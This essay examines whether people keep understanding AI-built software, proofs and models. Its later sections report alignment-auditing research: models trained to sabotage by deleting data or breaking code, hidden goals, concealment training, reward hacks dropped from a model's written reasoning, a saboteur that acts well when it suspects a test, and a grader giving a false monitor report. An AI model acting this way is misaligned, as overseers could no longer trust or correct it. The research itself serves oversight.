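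Hours saved don't measure understanding, however, and the bank had an interest in making the tool sound useful. *Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding* (Nam et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 32 people worked on unfamiliar code. Participants completed more of their tasks with an AI assistant in their editor than with web search, but the researchers found no clear improvement in speed or understanding. Current models are much stronger than the ones available then, so a new experiment might have different results.

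Programmers can also check a model's account of old code by rewriting the program from that account, running both versions on the same inputs, and comparing the results, much as Wheeler compared compilers. This is an independent check, but it catches only errors that show up on the inputs they try.

The people in these examples already knew how to program, and used AI to learn about one system. Shen and Tamkin's participants were learning a new tool, and those who delegated everything to AI learned little. AI could therefore help this generation of engineers understand old software while leaving the next one less able to do so. To avoid that, a company would have to keep training people, even when training costs more than letting a model do the work.

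### Testing whether anyone understands

Checking that software works doesn't show whether a company's engineers still understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which engineers and researchers at AI companies have to explain their work to outside experts. If they can't, development of that work would stop until they can.

An audit would go like this:

1. Auditors who have spent time learning the company's systems choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the way the company trains models. They prepare questions without telling the people responsible.
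2. The company sends some of those people to a meeting of about 90 minutes, at short notice so that they can't cram.
3. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it fails and how it has changed. The team may use AI to find and display things, but not to analyze them or produce answers.
4. The auditors grade the team as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
5. After a failure, the company can't release anything that depends on the work until the team passes a follow-up. Repeated failures can cost a whole department its permission to release, and force the company to withdraw earlier releases.

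At least one person on the team has to give an adequate answer to each important question, but nobody has to understand everything. This fits the group definition of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the people who continue the work two months to relearn an important system after an expert leaves. They also want to protect individuals from punishment for a failed audit, partly because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to cheat.

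The paper includes two invented examples, which a Claude model drafted and the authors edited. In one, a team answers general questions about its design well but fails on a follow-up question. In the other, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline passes because it knows exactly what it left out.

Auditors would examine only a sample. If a fraction f of a company's work would fail, and they choose n pieces at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

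1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Bodkin and colleagues use this to calculate how many audits are needed for a 99 percent chance. They assume that an audit always detects a lack of understanding. The last column assumes that it detects only half of the cases.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits needed if each detects every case | Audits needed if each detects half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 90 | 182 |
| 10 percent | 44 | 90 |
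| 25 percent | 17 | 35 |

Even in the last column, a company that had lost track of a quarter of its work would probably find out within 35 audits. But audits would be slow to detect an early decline in understanding, so Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to look for warning signs, such as engineers who rarely comment on each other's code.

A study of public software projects from 224 organizations compared early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026. The amount of code that a regular contributor submitted rose by a median of 183 percent. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent on other changes. Since 2.83 × 0.36 is about 1.0 and 2.83 × 0.46 is about 1.3, reviewers may have been writing roughly as many comments as before across almost three times as much code. This calculation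 is rough because the two sets of figures cover different groups.

The review data are weaker evidence about understanding. Reviewers might comment less because the code has fewer mistakes or because an AI reviewer has already pointed them out. People still reviewed about 80 percent of the changes without signs of AI use. The rate for changes with such signs was about 8 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The clearest drop was among 42 accounts that use automated tools to submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of these changes in early 2024 and less than 30 percent later, although the decline was smaller in projects that were active throughout. Public projects may also differ from private code at AI companies.

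In a trial at one company, two auditors would complete 22 audits in about three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that this would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours from the company's staff. They leave out the cost of training the auditors and giving them access to internal systems, but the direct cost would still be small for a company of this size. Stopping work after a failure could cost far more, especially if competitors kept going, and the companies might press for easier audits. Bodkin and colleagues therefore favor eventually requiring the audits by law, with auditors the companies can't choose.

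No AI company has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the first trial might be hard to interpret, because if every team passed, either the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. The trial could distinguish these by including some teams that had deliberately not studied the work they were presenting. If those teams also passed, the audit was too easy.

The audits mostly test whether people can explain their work, which is only one part of comprehension. A team might explain a system well and still be unable to repair it without AI. Emergency drills like Cloudflare's, in which engineers had to fix a planted fault with the models switched off, would test repair skills more directly.

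Under the proposal, staff also don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, beyond what the industry generally knows. This is reasonable, because otherwise every team would fail. But a company could then pass every audit even if its staff understood its training code much better than they understood its models.

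## Mathematical proofs written by AI and understood afterwards by people

A mathematical proof covers every case, whereas testing a rewritten program against the old one covers only some of the possible inputs. A computer can also check a proof step by step, so mathematicians can know that a result is right before anybody understands why it is true. This became common in 2026, because AI models produced hundreds of proofs that nobody understood when they came out. In a few cases, people have since worked out why the results are true.

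### How a proof checker works

In a fully written-out proof, each step follows by a fixed rule from a definition, an axiom or an earlier step. Take the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. By definition, the numbers are 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers. The rules of arithmetic turn 2m + 2n into 2(m + n), which is even by definition. A program that contains the definition and the rules can check this proof, and will reject it if someone writes 2mn instead of 2(m + n).

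Lean is the usual language for AI-written mathematics. People and AI models write proofs in it with help from a large body of software that searches for steps and fills in details. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks each step. If the kernel works, it rejects any proof that a mistake elsewhere has made invalid, so nobody has to trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof.

Somebody still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to such claims, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice the mistake, since nobody could prove the false version. The opposite mistake, accidentally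 adding conditions that no numbers can meet, is more dangerous because the theorem would then apply to no numbers and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

Some statements also depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to write a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups on the list, and describes Axiom's successful proof as the best evidence that the statement is right.

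This is less circular than it sounds, because a working kernel would catch some wrong definitions. If a definition replaced a real group with something else, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false, so the kernel would reject any proof. But a definition that accidentally let extra groups onto the list could go unnoticed. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that translating all of mathematics into Lean badly would probably do lasting damage.

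### Who checks the checker

The kernel can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, describes a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof, but Breitner has not seen a model try this unless somebody told it to.

Lean's developers wrote much of it in Lean (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026), but checking a proof doesn't require circular trust, because the official kernel is in C++ and anyone can export a proof and run it through a kernel that somebody else wrote. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) announced four additional kernels and a single command that runs a proof through all of them. Because the kernels can disagree, this checks each one independently, although it wouldn't expose a flaw in the logic they all implement.

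Claude wrote one of the new kernels, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche is consistent, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a contradiction, and the official kernel checked that proof. Con-leche is written in Lean, so a bug in Lean's compiler could still undermine it. Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust because the Rust compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling relies on similar reasoning.

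The consistency proof assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Some assumption like this will always remain, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

Independent checks become harder to run as proofs get longer. When Anthropic asked Xena's writer to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the writer's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend the writer a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so the outside checker depended on the company whose work they were checking. In October, de Moura wrote that the current way of running additional kernels did not scale to proofs that large. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Breitner reports that people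 turned to con-leche to check it.

*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of that proof, and de Moura gives the other figures in the table. The last column assumes somebody reads one line per second for eight hours a day.

| Lean code | Lines | Working days to read |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, the main library, which human experts check | 2.5 million | 87 |
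| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 451 |
| The Riemann hypothesis | 17.4 million | 604 |
| The general Courtade–Kumar theorem | 50 million | 1,736 |

Someone who reads every line of a proof may still not understand the theorem. Even before AI wrote proofs, people could check a proof without fully understanding it. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had doubts about a difficult proof of his own, so a team led by Johan Commelin translated it into Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified the proof and even simplified it "without fully understanding" it.

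### A counterexample explained within a day

On July 20, 2026, Alpöge announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is never zero, two different inputs that are close enough together always give different outputs. According to the conjecture, two different inputs would then give different outputs however far apart they were.

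Anthropic's Claude Fable helped find a map from three numbers to three numbers that breaks this rule. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different inputs give the same output. The third of its three formulas is

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

For x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2, this comes to 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. It is also 0 for x = 0, y = 0 and z = −1/4, and the other two formulas also take equal values at these two points. A patient student could check the whole counterexample by hand. People also verified it in Lean on the day it was announced, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies it in Isabelle, an unrelated proof checker.

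None of this explained why such a map exists. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote an explanation the next day, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026). He wrote that the bare formulas looked like "a massive miracle". In a map of this kind, the determinant can have about 1,300 terms that must all cancel, while each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

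Tao's post reworks a geometric explanation that had already appeared. It goes roughly like this:

1. Start with a map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. For example, t − 1 times t² − 5t + 6 gives a cubic with roots 1, 2 and 3.
2. Different inputs can give the same output. The same cubic is also t − 2 times one quadratic, and t − 3 times another.
3. Inputs that are close together give different outputs. If the linear factor was t − 1 and the roots of the product shift slightly to 1.01, 2 and 3, the new linear factor must be t − 1.01. This works as long as the two factors have no root in common. (Multiplying one factor by a number and dividing the other by it also leaves the product unchanged, so Tao adds a condition that prevents this.)
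4. The map still has too many dimensions. The two factors have five coefficients between them, and the product has four. The condition in step 3 removes one dimension from the inputs, and allowing only certain products removes one from both sides, which leaves three and three.
5. The remaining inputs form a curved three-dimensional shape. With the right choice in step 4, polynomial formulas can straighten it into ordinary three-dimensional space, and the result is essentially the original counterexample.

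The explanation accounts for almost everything except why the shape in step 5 can be straightened. Tao says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for this and verifies it by calculation. He also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. Neither he nor his readers depend on the chatbot, because the post contains the algebra and anyone can redo it.

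*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of x, y and z appear in the counterexample's formulas but leaves the coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction produces the coefficients too, so how much of the counterexample a reader still finds mysterious depends partly on which explanation they have read.

### An exposition by four specialists

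The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was much harder to understand. The conjecture had been open since 2008 and concerns how many bits a computer has to look up in a long random string to answer a yes-or-no question. It implies that for most strings, a quantum computer can't answer the question with exponentially fewer lookups than an ordinary one.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had reduced this to a question about polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

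f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. According to the conjecture, every such polynomial, in any number of bits, has a bit whose influence is at least some fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the polynomial's values and d is its degree.

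David Turturean, of the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), had a non-public Anthropic model work on the problem. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, reports that the model wrote its first complete proof on the third day and that Lean accepted it. That proof gave the 22nd power of v/d. When asked to continue, the model improved this to the 11th power and then the 7th. It also wrote the first draft of the paper, which Turturean edited.

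PSI told Aaronson about the result several weeks before announcing it on November 6, and he referred PSI to Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August. The specialists' own account, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), is dated November 10, so they probably took a few weeks at most to understand the proof. They used Anthropic's public models while working on it.

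Their exposition begins with certificates. A certificate for an input is a set of its bits that is enough to settle the answer, whatever the other bits are. A certificate for "yes" and a certificate for "no" must disagree on at least one bit, since otherwise a single input could contain both. If certificates are small, some bit should therefore matter often. In fact, if every "yes" input has a certificate of at most a bits and every "no" input has one of at most b, then flipping some bit changes the answer with probability at least

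4 × P(yes) × P(no) / (ab).

Mathematicians already knew this version. To use it on a polynomial with values between 0 and 1, they would count values above some threshold as "yes" and the rest as "no". But inputs whose values lie very close to the threshold may need enormous certificates, and even a few such inputs make a and b useless. The new proof avoids this problem with an inequality that averages over inputs, so rare bad cases have little effect. It also gives each bit in a certificate a weight instead of including it or leaving it out.

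Blanc and colleagues organized the proof around four main steps, connected each to earlier research, and shortened it by accepting a weaker bound. Their bound has the same powers of the variance and the degree as the model's first version. Rearranging and simplifying a proof is good evidence of understanding, because it requires changing the proof deliberately and still reaching the theorem.

Even so, part of the proof remains somewhat mysterious. One step uses a nonzero determinant to show that a certain pairing of inputs must exist, but it doesn't give a direct method for constructing the pairs. Turturean lists finding such a method as an open question. Blanc and colleagues told PSI that the proof brings everything together "in a rather magical way".

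When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he did not understand the proof. He says he believed it because Lean had checked it and human experts had gone through and understood it. By the group definition of understanding, that is enough to count as understanding, as long as he can find those experts and ask them.

### An algorithm that people checked themselves

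On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. A linear-time algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the network. One that makes random choices already existed, and the best algorithm without random choices was so close to linear that the difference would be barely noticeable in practice. But finding a linear-time algorithm without random choices had been a major open problem for decades, and the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it.

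*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the three authors, who credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it. It is unclear how long this took or whether they used AI to simplify it. Other people can test the algorithm by running it alongside an older one and comparing the costs of the trees they produce, but only a proof can show that it is fast enough on every possible network.

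### The other 722

People chose these three results because they were famous, short enough to study, or close to their own work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Xena, about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did.

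However, Lean code doesn't always cover a paper's main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not even state the main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Xena's writer saw no reason to expect the remaining code to fail, but in many cases nobody had yet run the tests systematically.

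Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, that people had understood almost none of the proofs. Nobody seems to have published a count of the understood proofs since. If each of the 372 results took four specialists three weeks, understanding them all would take about 86 person-years. Mathematicians could manage that, but new results keep arriving. On the day the spanning-tree paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another conjecture that had been open since the 1970s.

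One of the 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "impossible to read" without AI. The paper did not clearly state two properties of one of its main components, so she asked Astra about them, and it pieced them together from claims scattered through the text.

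This is very close to the circle in the original argument, in which people need AI to understand what AI has made. Lean doesn't completely solve this, because it certified the theorem but not Astra's explanation of the proof, which could be wrong even if the proof is correct. But Moshkovitz could compare the explanation with the paper, and if she used it to rewrite the proof, she could have Lean check her version.

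That depends on there being people like Moshkovitz and the four specialists, who had spent years on these problems before AI solved them and from whom others can learn. Aaronson writes that some graduate students built their whole research programs around his conjecture. Fewer students may do that if they expect AI to solve such problems first, and the next generation might then find the proofs much harder to understand.

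### What an AI-run agency lacks

An understanding of a proof is unusually easy to recover. The Jacobian conjecture means the same thing as it did before Fable disproved it, and people can check the counterexample in an afternoon. A theorem also doesn't change while people study it, and taking a year to understand it does no serious harm.

Suppose that AI models run an agency that pays disability benefits, and officials no longer understand how it decides claims. The officials could still state some requirements precisely, such as paying each approved person the amount a formula sets. A proof checker could then verify a proof that the software always pays that amount, even if no official could read the code.

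But nobody can define in advance exactly who is too ill to work. Doctors disagree about individual cases, and courts and legislatures change the rules. Applicants also learn which descriptions of an illness get claims approved and change theirs to match, so an explanation of the system that was right in March may be wrong by June. People also need their payments every month. Officials would have to investigate a sample of refused claims to find out whether the agency was wrongly refusing people, which would cost far more than running a proof-checking kernel and give a less certain answer.

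## AI models used to explain AI models

Officials at that benefits agency could ask a second AI model why the first one refuses certain claims. Researchers who study AI models already use models this way, because a model has no source code that explains its behavior. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does well at its tasks. People write the training program but don't choose the individual weights, so nobody can look up what a given weight is for, and working it out by hand would take far too long.

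Using one AI model to explain another is riskier than using AI to read old software. The two models may have learned from much the same text, by similar methods and at the same company, so they may share faults. A model that habitually flatters its users, for example, might not recognize flattery as a fault in another model.

### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number for every token, and researchers say it activates when this number is high. To find out what a neuron responds to, people used to read the passages where it activated most and guess what those passages had in common.

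Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, do the guessing for every neuron in the much older GPT-2. This is called automated interpretability. Class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call the model under study the subject and the other one the explainer. The Decoder describes three steps, which for a neuron that activates on periods would go like this:

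1. GPT-4 reads some passages, along with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "periods at the ends of sentences".
2. GPT-4 gets this explanation and a passage without the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will activate at each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations. The closer they match, the higher the explanation scores.

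OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and the researchers found many interesting ones that GPT-4 had not explained well. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Scores improved when GPT-4 was prompted to generate counterexamples and revise its explanations. The method worked less well when the model being explained was larger.

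The low scores at least show that an explanation could fail the test. Each explanation was scored against GPT-2's real activations, which GPT-4 could not influence. But GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and interpreted them. If it used a phrase in an odd sense when writing an explanation and read it in the same sense when interpreting it, the explanation would score well and still mislead a person.

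A high score also doesn't show what function a neuron serves in the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. OpenAI's explanations described only a correlation, so even good ones could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied two strict tests to GPT-4's explanations of another model's neurons. If a neuron represents a concept, as its explanation claims, it should activate on every text that refers to the concept and on no others. Changing the neuron should also change how the model handles the concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates on the first test, and in the second, changing the neurons had little or no effect. People who relied on these explanations would therefore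 have been bad at predicting the model and at changing it deliberately.

### Searching for flaws that researchers planted

By 2025 researchers were giving AI models a larger job, alignment auditing, which means searching a model for unwanted tendencies such as flattering users or pursuing a hidden goal. When people audit a new model and find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is fine or they missed something. Researchers can test auditors by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether they find it. But people who know what the flaw is can't repeat the test, and there are few expert auditors.

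An AI agent can start over any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents for different parts of an audit.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret | 13 percent of attempts |
| Many investigators, with another agent combining their findings | The same | 42 percent |
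| Evaluation builder | Write a test that distinguishes models with a given flaw from models without it | 88 percent of attempts |
| Red-teaming agent | Find unspecified flaws through hundreds of conversations | 7 of 10 planted flaws |

The investigator agent could talk to the model, search its training data, and use interpretability tools to examine its internals. In one run, those tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by checking the model's answers. Many runs failed because the agent fixated on its first idea.

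Running many investigators helped, but less than one might hope. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13 percent chance of finding the goal, would find it at least once about 75 percent of the time. Either the investigators tended to fail together, or the agent that combined their findings often failed to recognize the right one.

Anthropic had used the hidden-goal model while developing the investigator, so 42 percent may be too high an estimate for an unfamiliar model. Planted flaws may also differ from the ones that models acquire by accident. The red-teaming agent found its seven flaws by producing many suspicious conversations, which a person then had to read.

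Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*. They took Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, and planted each of 14 flaws in four ways, making 56 models. Some flaws appear in nearly every conversation, while others are narrow. One narrow flaw makes the model praise everything that Anthropic's researchers show it but treat everybody else normally.

The investigator agent, which runs on Claude, could submit up to ten guesses about each model. When it used conversation alone, its guesses included the right one about 37 percent of the time. The best additional tools raised this above 50 percent without access to the model's internals. One tool had the target model write messages as various imaginary users. The model that flatters Anthropic wrote some from people who said they worked there, and when the agent sent these back as ordinary messages, the model responded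 with effusive praise.

Interpretability tools had mixed results. The best was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer plain-English questions about activations. Anthropic has tested whether such models can handle questions far from their training, including questions about flaws that later training introduced. On some of the models that quietly oppose AI regulation, the oracle raised the agent's success rate from 0 to 88 percent, but its answers were sometimes too vague to help. The agent also often failed to use good evidence. It tried a tool five or ten times and then went back to ordinary conversation, or it saw the planted behavior and mistook it for a quirk.

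### An audit that needed a person

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the kind of audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An auditing agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models, from about 700 starting instructions. Then Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

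Bowman got all five models right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for the others. Someone who flipped a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32, so this is good but not overwhelming evidence. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding what they did.

By itself, the agent identified only one saboteur. It had usually noticed the sabotage in individual conversations and gave those conversations high scores, but the evidence disappeared when it summarized all of them. If 10 out of 2,000 conversations score 10 for bad behavior and the rest score 3, the average is 3.035, which looks the same as 3. Bowman found the saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

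Treutlein and colleagues point out that the harmless versions behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases. Compared with those released models, all three saboteurs would have stood out without a person's help. Subtler saboteurs would presumably be harder for both people and the agent to catch.

### What decides whether an explanation is right

These methods combine steps that can expose a mistake with steps that depend on an AI model's judgment.

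| Step | What decides the result |
|---|---|
| Predicting a neuron's activations on new text | The neuron's real activations |
| Changing a part of the model | What the model then does |
| Looking for a planted flaw | The researchers' record of what they planted |
| Deciding whether a guess matches the planted flaw | In AuditBench, another AI model |
| Summarizing thousands of conversations | The auditing agent |
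| Saying what a neuron or behavior means | The explainer |

The first three are independent checks, because their results can contradict whatever the explainer produces. A person can take over the fourth with little effort by comparing a few short descriptions. The fifth takes more time, but Bowman needed to read only the worst conversations.

Choosing between explanations is harder to automate, because two explanations can make the same predictions on every text that researchers try. For example, a neuron that activates on periods might only detect them, or it might also cause the model to capitalize the next word. Researchers then have to think of an experiment that would distinguish the two explanations, such as increasing the neuron's activation in the middle of a sentence to see whether the model writes a capital letter.

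Even the independent checks have a weakness that Regnault's comparisons of thermometers did not, because a model can react to being tested. One of the saboteur models was ordered to release another model without permission. Its written reasoning included the possibility that the order was a test, and it refused partly because good behavior might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. Someone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good conduct.

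### When a model's account differs from its conduct

A simpler approach is to ask a model what it is doing, and AuditBench measured how well that works. Before being trained to conceal their flaws, models that had learned a flaw from example conversations confessed to it about 9 percent of the time, and those that had learned it from documents describing the flaw confessed about 51 percent of the time. After the most effective concealment training, the rates fell to about 1 and 2 percent, although the models still had their flaws.

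Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to see how a model reached its answer. During training, a model may discover reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might write one that only prints the answers to the test cases. In one small training run, Google unintentionally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. Researchers have done something similar on purpose.

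Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the result. Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the model began with 100 hacks and that hacks increased by 26 percent, as the signs of them did.

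| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Roughly estimated, unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only about 10 percent. The 61 percent drop in hacking words would then mostly reflect the model writing less about the hacks it still mentioned. Anyone who judged the training by the model's vocabulary would have thought it was working very well.

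Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Avoiding that penalty may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models learned to hack while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This happened when the researchers added a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A plausible explanation is that the original model seldom wrote about cheating, so the penalty preserved innocent-sounding reasoning while the trained model's behavior changed.

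A model's own account is therefore a useful source of ideas about its behavior, but people who rely on it alone are like Vogel's driver with her fuel gauge. Google's researchers could find the mismatch because they had the solutions as well as the reasoning.

### Weaker, rival and local explainers

An older or weaker model might be a safer explainer, since people have had longer to learn its faults and it may be less able to deceive them, but weaker models explain less. In OpenAI's study, average explanation scores rose with the capability of the explainer. The studies also mostly used a strong model to explain a much weaker one, as GPT-4 did with GPT-2, whereas the most advanced models would have to be explained by weaker ones.

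A weaker model could still help explain a stronger one if tests of its explanations are reliable and easy to run. If only 5 percent of its explanations are right, researchers can test 1,000 of them on the stronger model and keep about 50. They would still miss any explanation too complicated for the weaker model to suggest.

A model from another developer is closer to the unrelated compiler in Wheeler's method. AuditBench already uses this arrangement, with an investigator that runs on Claude and main targets that are versions of Meta's Llama. The arrangement can work, though the results don't show that Claude did better than a Llama-based investigator would have. It also helps that the best tools needed no access to a model's internals, which companies don't usually share with competitors.

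The third possibility is an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, tried this in November with Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He was following up a paper by Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab, who had trained four small networks to play simple computer games on a 10-by-10 grid. They found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify what a network had learned to do from its weights alone. Willison reports that Qwen could do this too, on one of the paper's examples.

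A model that runs on a laptop is the kind of outside copy that breaks an availability loop. Willison writes in *64 posts tagged “qwen”* that this version of Qwen scores the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on a broad index of ability. But the network in Willison's experiment plays a simple game and is tiny compared with a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that Qwen could explain Astra, or even another copy of Qwen.

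The paper also reports a repair to a small but real language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often got stuck in reasoning loops. Astra traced the loops to a problem in the weights and changed about 128,000 of them, or 0.016 percent. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. The repair could have failed, so its success is much better evidence than a convincing explanation would be.

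Willison mentions two critics. Matthew Honnibal called the paper misleading because it mixes what a model can read directly from weights with what it can do by running code. Sean Goedecke argued that Astra's repair followed the same steps a human researcher would take. Goedecke's objection is reassuring for anyone worried about losing understanding, since people can follow and repeat a repair they would have made the same way.

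### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A second explainer is useful only if it catches things the first one misses. Suppose each model misses 10 percent of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of flaws get past both. If the second model also misses 60 percent of the flaws that got past the first, 6 percent get past both, and the second model adds much less than its 10 percent miss rate suggests.

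*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Some of the difference could come from wrong answers that are plausible enough to mislead people too. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar mistakes, as did larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies.

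Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, and that models grading other models' answers favored those that made mistakes similar to their own. Choosing another developer's model therefore helps less than it would if companies trained their models on unrelated material. But both studies measured mistakes on test questions, and models that miss the same facts might not miss the same flaws in each other.

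Using closely related models makes the problem worse. Treutlein and colleagues used a grader to measure how often the five models in the January audit sabotaged their work. The grader was itself one of the five, a version of Claude from which the researchers had made the other four. It was one of the two harmless models, but in one conversation during the audit, while acting as a monitor, it gave a clearly false report. The audit didn't depend on this grader alone, because the researchers knew which models they had trained to be saboteurs.

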